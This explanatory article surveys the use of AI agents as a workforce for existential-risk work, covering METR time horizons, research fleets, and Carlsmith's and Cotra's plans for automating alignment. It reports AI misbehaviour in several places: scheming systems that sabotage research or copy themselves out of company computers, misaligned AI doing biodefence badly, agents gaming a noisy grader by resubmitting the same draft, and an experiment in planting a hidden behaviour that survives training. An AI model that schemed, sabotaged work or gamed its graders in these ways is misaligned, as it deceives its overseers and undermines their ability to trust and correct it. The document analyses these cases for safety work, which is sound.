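# AI agents as a workforce for people and organisations working on existential risk

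## What it means to use AI agents as a workforce

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI systems that escape human control. Few people work full-time on reducing such risks, and some of them now hand part of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, without a human directing each step. Many agents working for one person or organisation make up a digital workforce.

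### The work, and how few people do it

Technical safety research is closest to ordinary computer science. It includes alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (limiting the damage a model could do if its aims are wrong). Strategy is closer to history or economics, and its broadest branch, macrostrategy, asks which large-scale choices most affect humanity's long-term future. Policy analysts compare laws, standards and treaties and draft new ones. People in biosecurity screen orders for synthetic DNA to prevent anyone from buying the makings of a pandemic virus, and watch for outbreaks early enough to contain them. Coordination means getting companies or governments that would all prefer a safer course to agree on one and trust each other to keep to it. Forethought's *AI Tools for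 Existential Security* (2025) lists ways AI could help across this range, from forecasting systems to automated negotiation and pathogen monitoring.

Much of this work is reading, writing and coding, and few people are available to do it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits that worry about existential risk from AI as "a small world". METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, is among the best known of them. Investors and AI companies study its main chart closely, yet it had about 30 people in the spring of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR warns on the chart's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some new models entirely for lack of capacity. Evaluating one model takes at least a week or two. The thousand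 or so test runs could in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs that look like cheating.

Extra labour is attractive to a group in that position. In March 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, argued on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that alignment had more promising projects than people to pursue them. He also argued that automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into research.

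### Agents, scaffolds and inference

Suppose somebody asks an agent to list every country that requires DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders. The agent searches the web, opens a ministry's page, finds only a draft law, searches for the final version without being told to, adds a row to a table and goes on to the next country. A chatbot, by contrast, would have answered from memory or from one search. Commercial models already do this kind of office work. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for filling out online forms, researching a question online and drafting the summary in the user's own document editor.

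The model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory, instructions and, where several agents work together, a division of labour. When the model writes a request to open a file, the scaffold opens it and returns the contents so the model can continue. In the DNA example, the scaffold would hold the search tool and the table, and perhaps a rule that every row must link to a legal text. The same model can do noticeably better or worse in a different scaffold, so METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set before taking its measurements.

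The closest thing to an agent's wage is the computing cost of inference, which means running a trained model. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test in which the outlet VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a program of about 8,400 lines. Each of four models had three attempts at each fault, with at most 70 tool calls per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts for about $89, Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 in nine for $29, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four for about a dollar. Raising the limit to 100 calls, a small change to the scaffold, let Opus match Fable's 10 successes for $33.

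### Time horizon

How large a job can one safely hand over? The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success. If $t$ is the human time, the curve has the form

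$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each model. The chance is one half where $b \ln t = a$, which puts the 50% horizon at $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is $e^{(a - \ln 4)/b}$, which is always shorter.

Time horizons have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and that the model completed some tasks that take a skilled person roughly 16 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at that point. The same model's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours. Taken at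 face value, the two numbers imply that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, which gives odds of about 16 to 1 on a one-hour task, even odds on a 16-hour task and 1 to 4 on a 64-hour task.

These figures are rough estimates. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The speed of doubling changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and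 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, though people often take it for the length of time the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. A two-hour horizon means roughly even odds of success across tasks that take people two hours, but the odds differ from task to task. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Launching ten copies of an agent and keeping the best result should therefore help only with the tasks where its results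 vary.

### Tool, drop-in worker, research fleet

People who talk about AI labour tend to picture it in one of three ways, and their picture strongly affects how they would set up the work. In one hypothetical case, a biosecurity nonprofit wants a literature review on how often screening software misses a dangerous DNA sequence. An analyst has found 400 papers that look relevant, and each takes about 15 minutes to read for the review.

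With AI as a tool, the analyst does the review herself and uses a model for parts of it, such as suggesting better search terms, summarising a dense methods section or translating a paper from Chinese. She reads all 400 papers and makes every decision. If the model garbles a summary, she has a good chance of noticing because she has the paper open. But the reading takes her 100 hours before she can start writing.

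If she uses AI as a drop-in worker, she writes the brief she would give a new colleague, and one agent finds, selects and reads the papers and drafts the review. Instead of spending 100 hours on the review, she spends only as long as it takes to check the draft. But she no longer sees which papers the agent discarded or why, and if it misread the question in the first ten minutes, the rest of its work builds on that mistake. The agent also has to complete the review as a single task that would take a person more than 100 hours, far longer than the tasks METR has found agents complete even half the time.

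A research fleet is a digital workforce whose agents specialise in different steps of research. Here one agent proposes a search strategy and the analyst corrects it. Forty agents then read ten papers each and fill in the same form for each paper: which software the researchers tested, how many dangerous sequences got through, and the sentence that supports the number. Forty more agents repeat the work without seeing the first set of forms. The analyst settles the disagreements, checks a random sample of the entries where both sets agree, and has another agent search for evidence against the draft's conclusion.

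A fleet of agents is appealing partly because much of the work divides into short tasks. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. In the same way, reading 400 papers is a 15-minute task done 400 times, which is comfortably within the range of current agents. Weighing the evidence at the end does not divide up like that, and the analyst would be wise to do most of it herself. Once the fleet exists, she can run it again whenever a new paper appears. Forethought proposes similar software that would carry each new piece of information through a database and highlight where a strategy may need rethinking. However, somebody must design the fleet and keep it running. Two agents built on the same model may also well misread the same sentence in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement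 between two people.

### From Leike's proposal to the 2026 measurements

In 2022 Leike proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment". Researchers would build an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to align the next, stronger one, instead of solving the whole problem by hand. He expected this to work partly because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it, but he conceded that a very similar system might speed up general AI progress even more. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led a new OpenAI team that planned to build a trustworthy "human-level" alignment researcher and to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. Leike explained the plan on the podcast AXRP, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Ben Goldhaber and Jesse Hoogland objected to this drop-in worker model in early 2025, arguing that safety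 researchers should prepare to run fleets of agents and not wait for one artificial scientist. Forethought suggested that spring that around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be working on speeding up useful AI applications. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether anyone could automate alignment research safely, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, urged safety researchers to start automating their own work as soon as possible. These arguments concerned what agents would soon do, which researchers could measure in 2026.

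### What agents could do in autumn 2026

The most detailed figures come from inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives an idea of how dependable the intern is. Agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They did best at watching over training runs (79%) and worst at writing software for running models (25%), with analysis at 58%. Some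 work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI cautioned that part of its agents' improvement may reflect changes in what its researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Two thirds of those researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times, so running a small workforce of agents is already routine there. The central ideas behind the company's newest models still came mostly from people.

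Anyone delegating important work will want a success rate higher than 46%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to estimate how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, probably because METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear criterion of success that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

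Agents can still save a great deal of time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people using Claude Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours of active work as people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, did in eight, a ratio of 1.8. This ratio measures speed uplift, how many times faster a given task goes with AI, although the comparison here is with the older model rather than unaided work. Value uplift, how many times more valuable a person's whole output becomes, is usually smaller, because faster coding does not help with the other parts of a job.

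AI agents' main weakness is judgement, which existential-risk work needs a lot of. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Performance on some kinds of task was still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

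## Why the timing and direction of AI labour matter

An AI company can use the same agents as a biosecurity nonprofit and can afford many more of them. Most of the company's agents will probably help build a stronger model. If AI made every kind of research ten times faster, the dangers and the defences would both arrive ten times sooner. Laws, treaties and factories, which agents speed up much less, would have a tenth of the time to adjust. To lower existential risk, agents therefore have to start protective work early, do it in large numbers, or speed it up more than they speed up AI development.

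### Two feedback loops

In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith set out a deliberately crude model of the problem. The capability frontier is the most powerful system a developer has built so far. The safety range is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. If $C(t)$ is the frontier at time $t$ and $S(t)$ is the safety range, the developer has to keep

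$$C(t) \le S(t)$$

at every moment on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

Each side of the inequality has its own feedback loop. In the AI capability feedback loop, AI systems help build more capable ones, which then do the same, so $C$ rises faster and faster. In the AI safety feedback loop, more capable systems help with the work that keeps people safe. Alignment research raises $S$. Better estimates of how dangerous a model is and better coordination between governments can hold $C$ down until $S$ catches up. Carlsmith calls the deliberate use of AI labour for these purposes "AI for AI safety".

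In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most afraid of scenarios where huge numbers of fast AI workers advance AI capabilities while alignment research still depends on a few slow humans. Those humans will run out of time unless alignment turns out to be easy or somebody holds capabilities back. He doesn't want to count on alignment being easy, and he worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve.

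Carlsmith also argues that using automated researchers to solve alignment can't be harder than solving it without them. He takes Leike's "minimal viable product" to mean AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would fit that description, so building the lesser system is at most as hard. And if human researchers could have solved the whole problem alone, they could solve it with such help too, probably sooner. The argument only compares the two routes, and both could fail. Carlsmith thinks automated research would still be useful in that case for producing evidence of the danger.

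Using AI labour to reduce existential risk depends on AI becoming useful before it becomes uncontrollable. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems cannot do catastrophic harm and people get a great deal of high-quality work from them. He also describes what this would require in the worst case, where the systems are scheming (secretly working against the people who use them). People would have to recognise sabotaged research, which he considers especially hard for the more philosophical parts of alignment. They would also have to block other routes to harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers, and get the systems to do their best work.

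How long the sweet spot lasts depends on the speed of progress. If developers would take five years to cross it at today's pace, they would take six months if AI research went ten times as fast. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, therefore defends restraint as well as automation in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that even if AI does all of the alignment work, the amount of time it has to do that work still matters.

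### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who led grants for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, described a plan based on this kind of reasoning in a 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The plan is for "crunch time", which starts when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company and ends when AI systems are too powerful to control. During this period, progress that people had expected to take ten to thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months.

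Cotra doesn't expect benchmarks to show when AI has started to speed up AI research, because models keep reaching top scores while still posing no threat to the world. She would rather know what share of the changes to a company's code AI both writes and reviews, since requiring human approval for every change limits the speed. The clearest signal, though a late one, would be researchers inside the company making discoveries faster. In autumn 2026, people still supplied most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's newest models.

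Once the alarm has sounded, Cotra wants to redirect as much AI labour as possible from AI research to protection. Everything else she proposes depends on alignment, because people need to trust the systems doing the work. Agents that are good at finding security holes in weapons systems and power grids should patch them before attackers find them. In biodefence, she wants faster detection of new pathogens, faster development of medical countermeasures, and mass production of protective equipment and clean rooms. She also hopes, more speculatively, that AI will help people find the truth together, reach compromises and settle questions such as who gets the resources in space.

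She thinks such work should begin before crunch time, but that crunch time changes which projects are worth doing. With perhaps twelve months left, projects that pay off quickly are worth more than those that take years. If the models available then are good at AI research but poor at biodefence or moral philosophy, a developer can also use them to help build models that are better at those subjects.

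Cotra defends using AI to solve the problems that AI creates, which may sound reckless, by arguing that people have often done the same with other general-purpose technologies. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police have cars too. Computers let criminals break into systems, but they also let defenders search automatically for weak points. She admits that the comparison is limited, because police forces did not have a twelve-month deadline.

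Her plan works only if crunch time lasts at least six months or so and people can see it coming. If a system went from ordinary to superintelligent within days or weeks, people would probably not notice until it was too late. The plan also depends on the order in which abilities arrive. A system could be brilliant at making future models learn faster but useless for anything else, and then people would see the deadline coming but have no extra labour to meet it. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a specialised model that can design viruses could arrive before any model that knows enough about medicine and society to plan the response.

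Misaligned AI would be another obstacle, and Cotra thinks it would hinder all protective work, not just alignment research. A system that wanted to keep a bioweapon in reserve as a threat would have strong reason to do biodefence work badly. One that wanted to hide its aims would have reason not to help people think more clearly.

Cotra hopes that people would at least slow down at the brink, if not stop, and would rather spread the transition over ten or twenty years than go through it in one. She thinks the share of AI labour that goes into making more and better AI could be anywhere from nearly 100%, the default, to 0%, a complete stop. The redirected labour would give people something useful to do with the time they gain. She even thinks it might be worth pushing capabilities a little further, if developers could make AI much better at biodefence without making it uncontrollable. This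 part of the plan is the most open to abuse, since any company could describe its next model in those terms. Carlsmith accepts that "AI for AI safety" could give cover to people who push ahead dangerously, but he replies that one should judge the idea on its merits and look for other ways to limit the misuse.

### What a few months could change

Forethought's case for acting before crunch time centres on Cotra's worry about the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose that models able to help design a dangerous virus will appear in March, and software that reliably catches orders for its DNA will appear in June, leaving three months of exposure. Finishing the software four months earlier would put it in place in February, before the threat exists. If the software were due two years after the threat, the same four months would only cut the exposure from 24 months to 20.

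Fast progress makes a reversal more likely. Two abilities that would appear 20 months apart at today's pace would appear two months apart if AI progressed ten times as fast. But collecting data, building an interface and persuading a health ministry to try a new tool would still take people months. Whoever does this work in advance can have the tool running soon after a good enough model comes out.

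Most of Forethought's suggestions are practical tasks. Somebody could collect examples of past errors to train AI that helps leaders avoid terrible decisions. Somebody could also write a benchmark for negotiation software, because developers tend to improve what they can measure. A scaffold can be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, provided it helps during a critical period. People can also lobby those who decide where computing power goes, or try to improve the reputation of a tool that nobody trusts yet. A group can generally do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application more often requires a consensus.

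This is why Forethought wants around 30% of the field working on such applications already, and perhaps more than half by the time they become very important. It expects this work often to have more leverage than direct technical research, because it steers much more labour. It also expects people to get in each other's way less than in politics, where many compete for a few important points of influence. The percentages are guesses with no calculation behind them, and Forethought gives no past case in which a few months' head start reversed the order of a threat and its remedy.

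MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that bringing useful AI forward by a few months could provide a huge amount of labour at a crucial time. This is hardly independent support, since they cite Forethought's paper for this claim and MacAskill works at Forethought.

### Does safety research gain as much as AI development?

A head start is easier to win if AI speeds up protective work at least as much as it speeds up AI development, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Agents do better where they can check their own results, and companies can train models on tasks that a computer can mark. Developers can measure whether a change to training raised a model's score, but alignment researchers seldom have a score for whether a model is trustworthy. In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum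 LessWrong, Carlsmith called it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

One forecast puts numbers on the question. Its author asked in which order ten areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speed-up, meaning that a field makes ten years' worth of progress in one. Five of the areas are safety research:

- interpretability
- alignment theory
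- scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people check AI work that they could not check alone
- control
- tests for dangerous capabilities

The other five make AI more capable:

- better algorithms for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text
- better methods for the later stages of training
- production of training data
- scaffolds for agents
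- cheaper training and running of models

The author, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each scored every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means the factor makes it easier for AI to speed up the area. The author's scores carried five-eighths of the total weight, and the three models' scores carried the rest. The table shows the weight of each factor and the average score of the five areas on each side.

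| Factor | Weight | Safety research | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Labour, not computing power, is what runs short | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
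| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Areas of AI development generally score higher than safety areas. Scaffolds for agents have the highest score (7.35), followed by cheaper training and running of models (7.09). The highest-scoring safety areas are tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and control (5.78), while alignment theory has the lowest score of all ten areas (4.04). Pre-training (5.37) is the only area of AI development that scores below any safety area. Its experiments use so much computing power that extra researchers, human or artificial, make less difference.

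The two factors with the most weight nearly cancel out, because clear feedback favours AI development about as much as the shortage of computing power favours safety research. Without the feedback factor, the two averages would differ by less than 0.1. The shortage of computing power would need a weight of about 5.4, more than twice what the author gave it, to make the two averages equal. The result therefore depends heavily on how much clear feedback matters, and the author, who spent about a week on the forecast, admits being quite unsure of the weights. The forecast also leaves out how well the work in each area divides among many agents and where humans would slow it down. The gap of 1.24 points can't be converted into a number of months.

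Some results from 2026 seem to fit poorly with the ranking. Testing for dangerous capabilities has the highest score among the safety areas, yet models could not design a useful new evaluation for METR. OpenAI's agents did worst at writing software for running models, although making models cheaper to run is part of the area with the second-highest score. Neither comparison is exact. For instance, agents may be much better at building and running an evaluation that a person has designed. But both suggest that a single score for a whole field hides large differences between its tasks.

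Cotra saw a similar unevenness among people she knew. Her friends who got large speed-ups from AI were safety researchers whose work, such as control and alignment experiments, looks much like ordinary machine learning. AI helped her far less with strategy and grant decisions. A safety group that mainly runs experiments may therefore gain nearly as much as an AI developer, while people who work on policy, negotiation or moral philosophy fall behind.

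The forecast illustrates what is at stake with two scenarios. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but does not greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. In the other, safety research speeds up sharply in 2030 while a lack of computing power still holds back AI development, so researchers solve key problems before the solutions are urgently needed.

To make the better order more likely, the author wants researchers to give more safety problems a measurable result, for example by building small models with a known flaw and testing which methods find it. Researchers could also write proposals detailed enough for agents to carry out, and publish their notes and failed experiments for agents to learn from. AI companies could help by giving safety researchers a new model for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

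### Better models, and faster ones

Some people would rather wait, because a team can spend six months on a scaffold for reading biology papers and then find that the next model does the job without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this can happen. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand just before AI transforms the search makes a difference only for the short period before that change. Carlsmith lists premature effort as a risk of his own proposal, and Forethought advises putting off some work until AI can do it cheaply.

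Forethought replies that markets have gaps and take time to fill them. Outsiders might bring forward a fashionable or obviously profitable tool by only a few weeks or months, but they might bring forward a tool that few customers would pay for or even think of by many months or even years. Cotra similarly expects companies to use AI for products people want to buy, and demand for biodefence and moral philosophy is relatively low. This is a good argument for building systems that monitor pathogens, but a much weaker one for building software that finds security holes, which companies have their own reasons to buy.

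Another worry is that this work speeds up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) responds that some applications, such as automated negotiation, seem peripheral to core AI progress. That argument doesn't apply to agents that do machine-learning research, because a scaffold that runs alignment experiments overnight can run other experiments too. The ten-area forecast describes a significant risk of this kind but still predicts that tools built for safety research will help safety much more than they speed up AI in general.

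Carlsmith also replies that people can prepare to use AI labour heavily once it exists without making it exist any sooner. He adds that companies already put so many resources into AI progress that safety-minded groups contribute little to it, so even a modest benefit for safety could outweigh the harm. This second point is probably right for a nonprofit of 30 people, but it is less convincing for safety researchers inside a leading AI company, whose colleagues can adopt a good research tool the same week it is built.

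### Will companies redirect their agents?

Cotra guessed that her crunch-time plan was most likely to fail because the companies would not carry it out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expected AI to play a growing part in their safety work. Anthropic has argued that researchers should soon tackle the danger of models sabotaging safety work, because models able to automate much of AI research would also take on the first alignment projects that people really rely on. But Cotra said that, at the time of her interview, the companies had made no quantitative claims about how much of their AI or human labour would go to safety during crunch time.

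She imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers, only 100 of them working on safety. That might still be more safety researchers than the company had before, but it would be one in a thousand, while the rest were rapidly making AI more powerful.

A law could require companies to use half of their computing power for safety, but it would have to define safety research, and checking compliance would take inspectors with deep technical knowledge. A contract among the companies to do the same might well violate antitrust law. Cotra would prefer each company to steadily raise the share it uses for safety as its models improve, since large corporations are bad at changing course suddenly. She would also like companies to report honestly how they divide their staff, inference and fine-tuning between safety and capabilities.

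Competition may not make this hopeless. People often think of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith gives a counterexample with two countries and invented numbers. A country that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and if both hold back the eventual risk is 10%. Let $U$ be the value to that country of a world under its own leadership, and $M$ the value of a world in which neither side dominates, with extinction counted as zero. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only if

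$$0.5\,U > 0.9\,M,$$

that is, if the country considers its own leadership more than 1.8 times as good as a shared world.

If the rival is racing, though, the country has a strong reason to race too, because Carlsmith puts the risk at 60% if the rival gets there first. It can then be stable for both countries to race or for both to hold back, and which happens depends largely on what each expects of the other. Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger will race in any case. He is more hopeful about rival companies within one country, because a government can impose the same rules on all of them.

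People outside the companies can't assume that anyone else will assign agents to their problem. This is one reason Cotra thinks funders should prepare to spend heavily on AI labour at crunch time.

### What can wait for later AI

On one view, everyone should work on alignment and leave the other problems, because an aligned superintelligence could solve them better than anyone can today, and if superintelligence turned out to be misaligned, they would no longer matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in a few cases. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, because both will probably come late, although they would like at least a few people to build up expertise.

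Other problems will arrive before AI can solve them. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country and entrench themselves. Superintelligence might come a year later, but the same people would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI might also damage public debate before it is good enough to help manage the damage.

The chance to deal with a problem sometimes comes long before the problem itself. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many countries later build drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so its successor could still be in force when space resources are worth fighting over.

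AI also can't shorten some of the processes that institutions and people depend on. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Terms of office last for years, and so does much of the training that officials need. Even in an emergency, procedure can add weeks of delay. In late 2020, the key US meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

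Some agreements are only possible while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so in principle they could agree now that the winner will share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to make that agreement.

Cotra suggests asking what AI will be worst at during crunch time, and doing that now. A small organisation can apply this rule of thumb more easily than a theory of which challenges come when. Her examples are stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment, which take a long time to build up, and ideas such as a treaty to slow AI down, which may need years of discussion before politicians consider them. A biosecurity group that followed her advice might leave its unread papers for next year's agents and have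 its staff look for a warehouse and a manufacturer.

Organisations need to arrange access to AI in advance. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. New procurement rules, confidentiality agreements with AI companies and staff training all take time, and a ministry that starts on them during an emergency will probably finish too late.

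## How one person or a small team directs many agents

An organisation gains little from good access to AI models if it has no practice in directing agents, and few people yet direct many at once. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. While using it, six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents running at a time. The seventh averaged 2.32, or 2.74 including the sub-agents that his main agents started.

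Before starting an agent, he writes a detailed plan and instructions for checking the work, so the agent can sometimes run for one to three hours or longer while he starts others. He switches frequently between projects and often has more than ten sessions open. On average, fewer than three agents are running, so most of the open sessions are probably waiting for him. Agents that work on the same program each get their own copy of the code, so they don't overwrite one another's changes.

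Most of the human work comes before and after the agents run. It forms a cycle of eight steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a task | A list of the team's regular work | One task with a result somebody can check | Nobody can tell a good result from a bad one |
| Write the specification | The question and the reason for asking it | Definitions, a format, limits and a standard of success | The standard rewards something other than what the team wants |
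| Supply context | Documents, examples, access to tools | Files that every agent can read | The crucial fact is in somebody's head or a private chat |
| Divide the work | The specification | Separate assignments with clear borders | Two agents do the same part and another part gets left out |
| Run the agents | Assignments, tools, a spending limit | Drafts and logs | Agents stop too early, or search endlessly for something that doesn't exist |
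| Check | Drafts, logs and original sources | Accepted, corrected and rejected results | There is too much to read |
| Merge | Accepted results | One table, report or program | Agents have used the same word in different senses |
| Store the feedback | Corrections | Better instructions and new test cases | A correction gets lost, or a mistaken one becomes a rule |

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a two-person policy institute wants to compare the rules on AI incident reporting in 30 countries, meaning any legal duty to tell a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm.

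### Choosing and specifying the task

Forethought recommends automating tasks that are worth doing on a larger scale, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current AI. The comparison is worth scaling up because the same questions have to be answered for 30 countries, and the institute will want to update the answers every year. It also divides easily, since an agent needs only one country's laws to answer for that country. It is less certain that current AI can do the work. Each country would take a person about four hours, and OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that take two to four hours. The two analysts need to test agents on a few countries before relying on them.

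How easily agents can check their own work also matters. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt explains that an agent that can write tests for a program, run them and fix whatever fails can keep improving the program for a long time, and one bad decision rarely ruins the result. For software engineering (SWE) tasks of this kind that need no new ideas, he estimates a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years.

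No set of tests can confirm a legal comparison, but a computer can confirm that a link opens and that a quoted sentence appears on the page. The analysts therefore write a specification that makes the answers easier to check:

- The question is whether a binding rule, in force on 1 December 2026, requires anyone to report a serious AI incident to a public authority.
- Each country gets eight entries: the status of the rule, who must report, what counts as an incident, the deadline, the authority, the penalty, whether reports become public, and the date of the legal text.
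- Every entry needs a link to an official text, the exact passage in the original language and a translation. News articles and law firms' summaries may help an agent find a law, but they can't support an entry.
- General duties to report cyberattacks or data breaches count only if the text mentions AI.
- European Union law goes in a separate note, so that agents don't enter the same regulation under every member state.
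- "None found" is an acceptable answer if the agent lists the registers and search terms it tried. After 40 searches it stops and reports what it has.

Writing this takes them four hours. Greenblatt spent one to two hours on guidance for his large software projects and reused much of it elsewhere.

Even a careful specification can reward the wrong thing. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, which works on AI safety, runs fleets of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time. Each fleet produces a couple of hundred submissions, which software scores and puts on a leaderboard. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes a run in which agents had to gather evidence for a blog post while another model graded their drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had concluded that the grades were partly random, so they kept resubmitting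 the same text in the hope of a lucky score. If 150 drafts are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average.

A scoring mistake led to a much better result in another Arcadia run. The task was to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, but the first attempts reached the top score. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team called this its most successful run by far and got roughly the same behaviour when it repeated the run with one agent fewer. It thinks the agents did well because, with no score left to improve, they were free to pursue the purpose of the task. One task and one repeat are weak evidence for that, but explaining the purpose in the specification takes almost no effort. If the institute asked only for as many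 reporting rules as possible, without saying what they were for, agents would have good reason to count every data-breach law they found.

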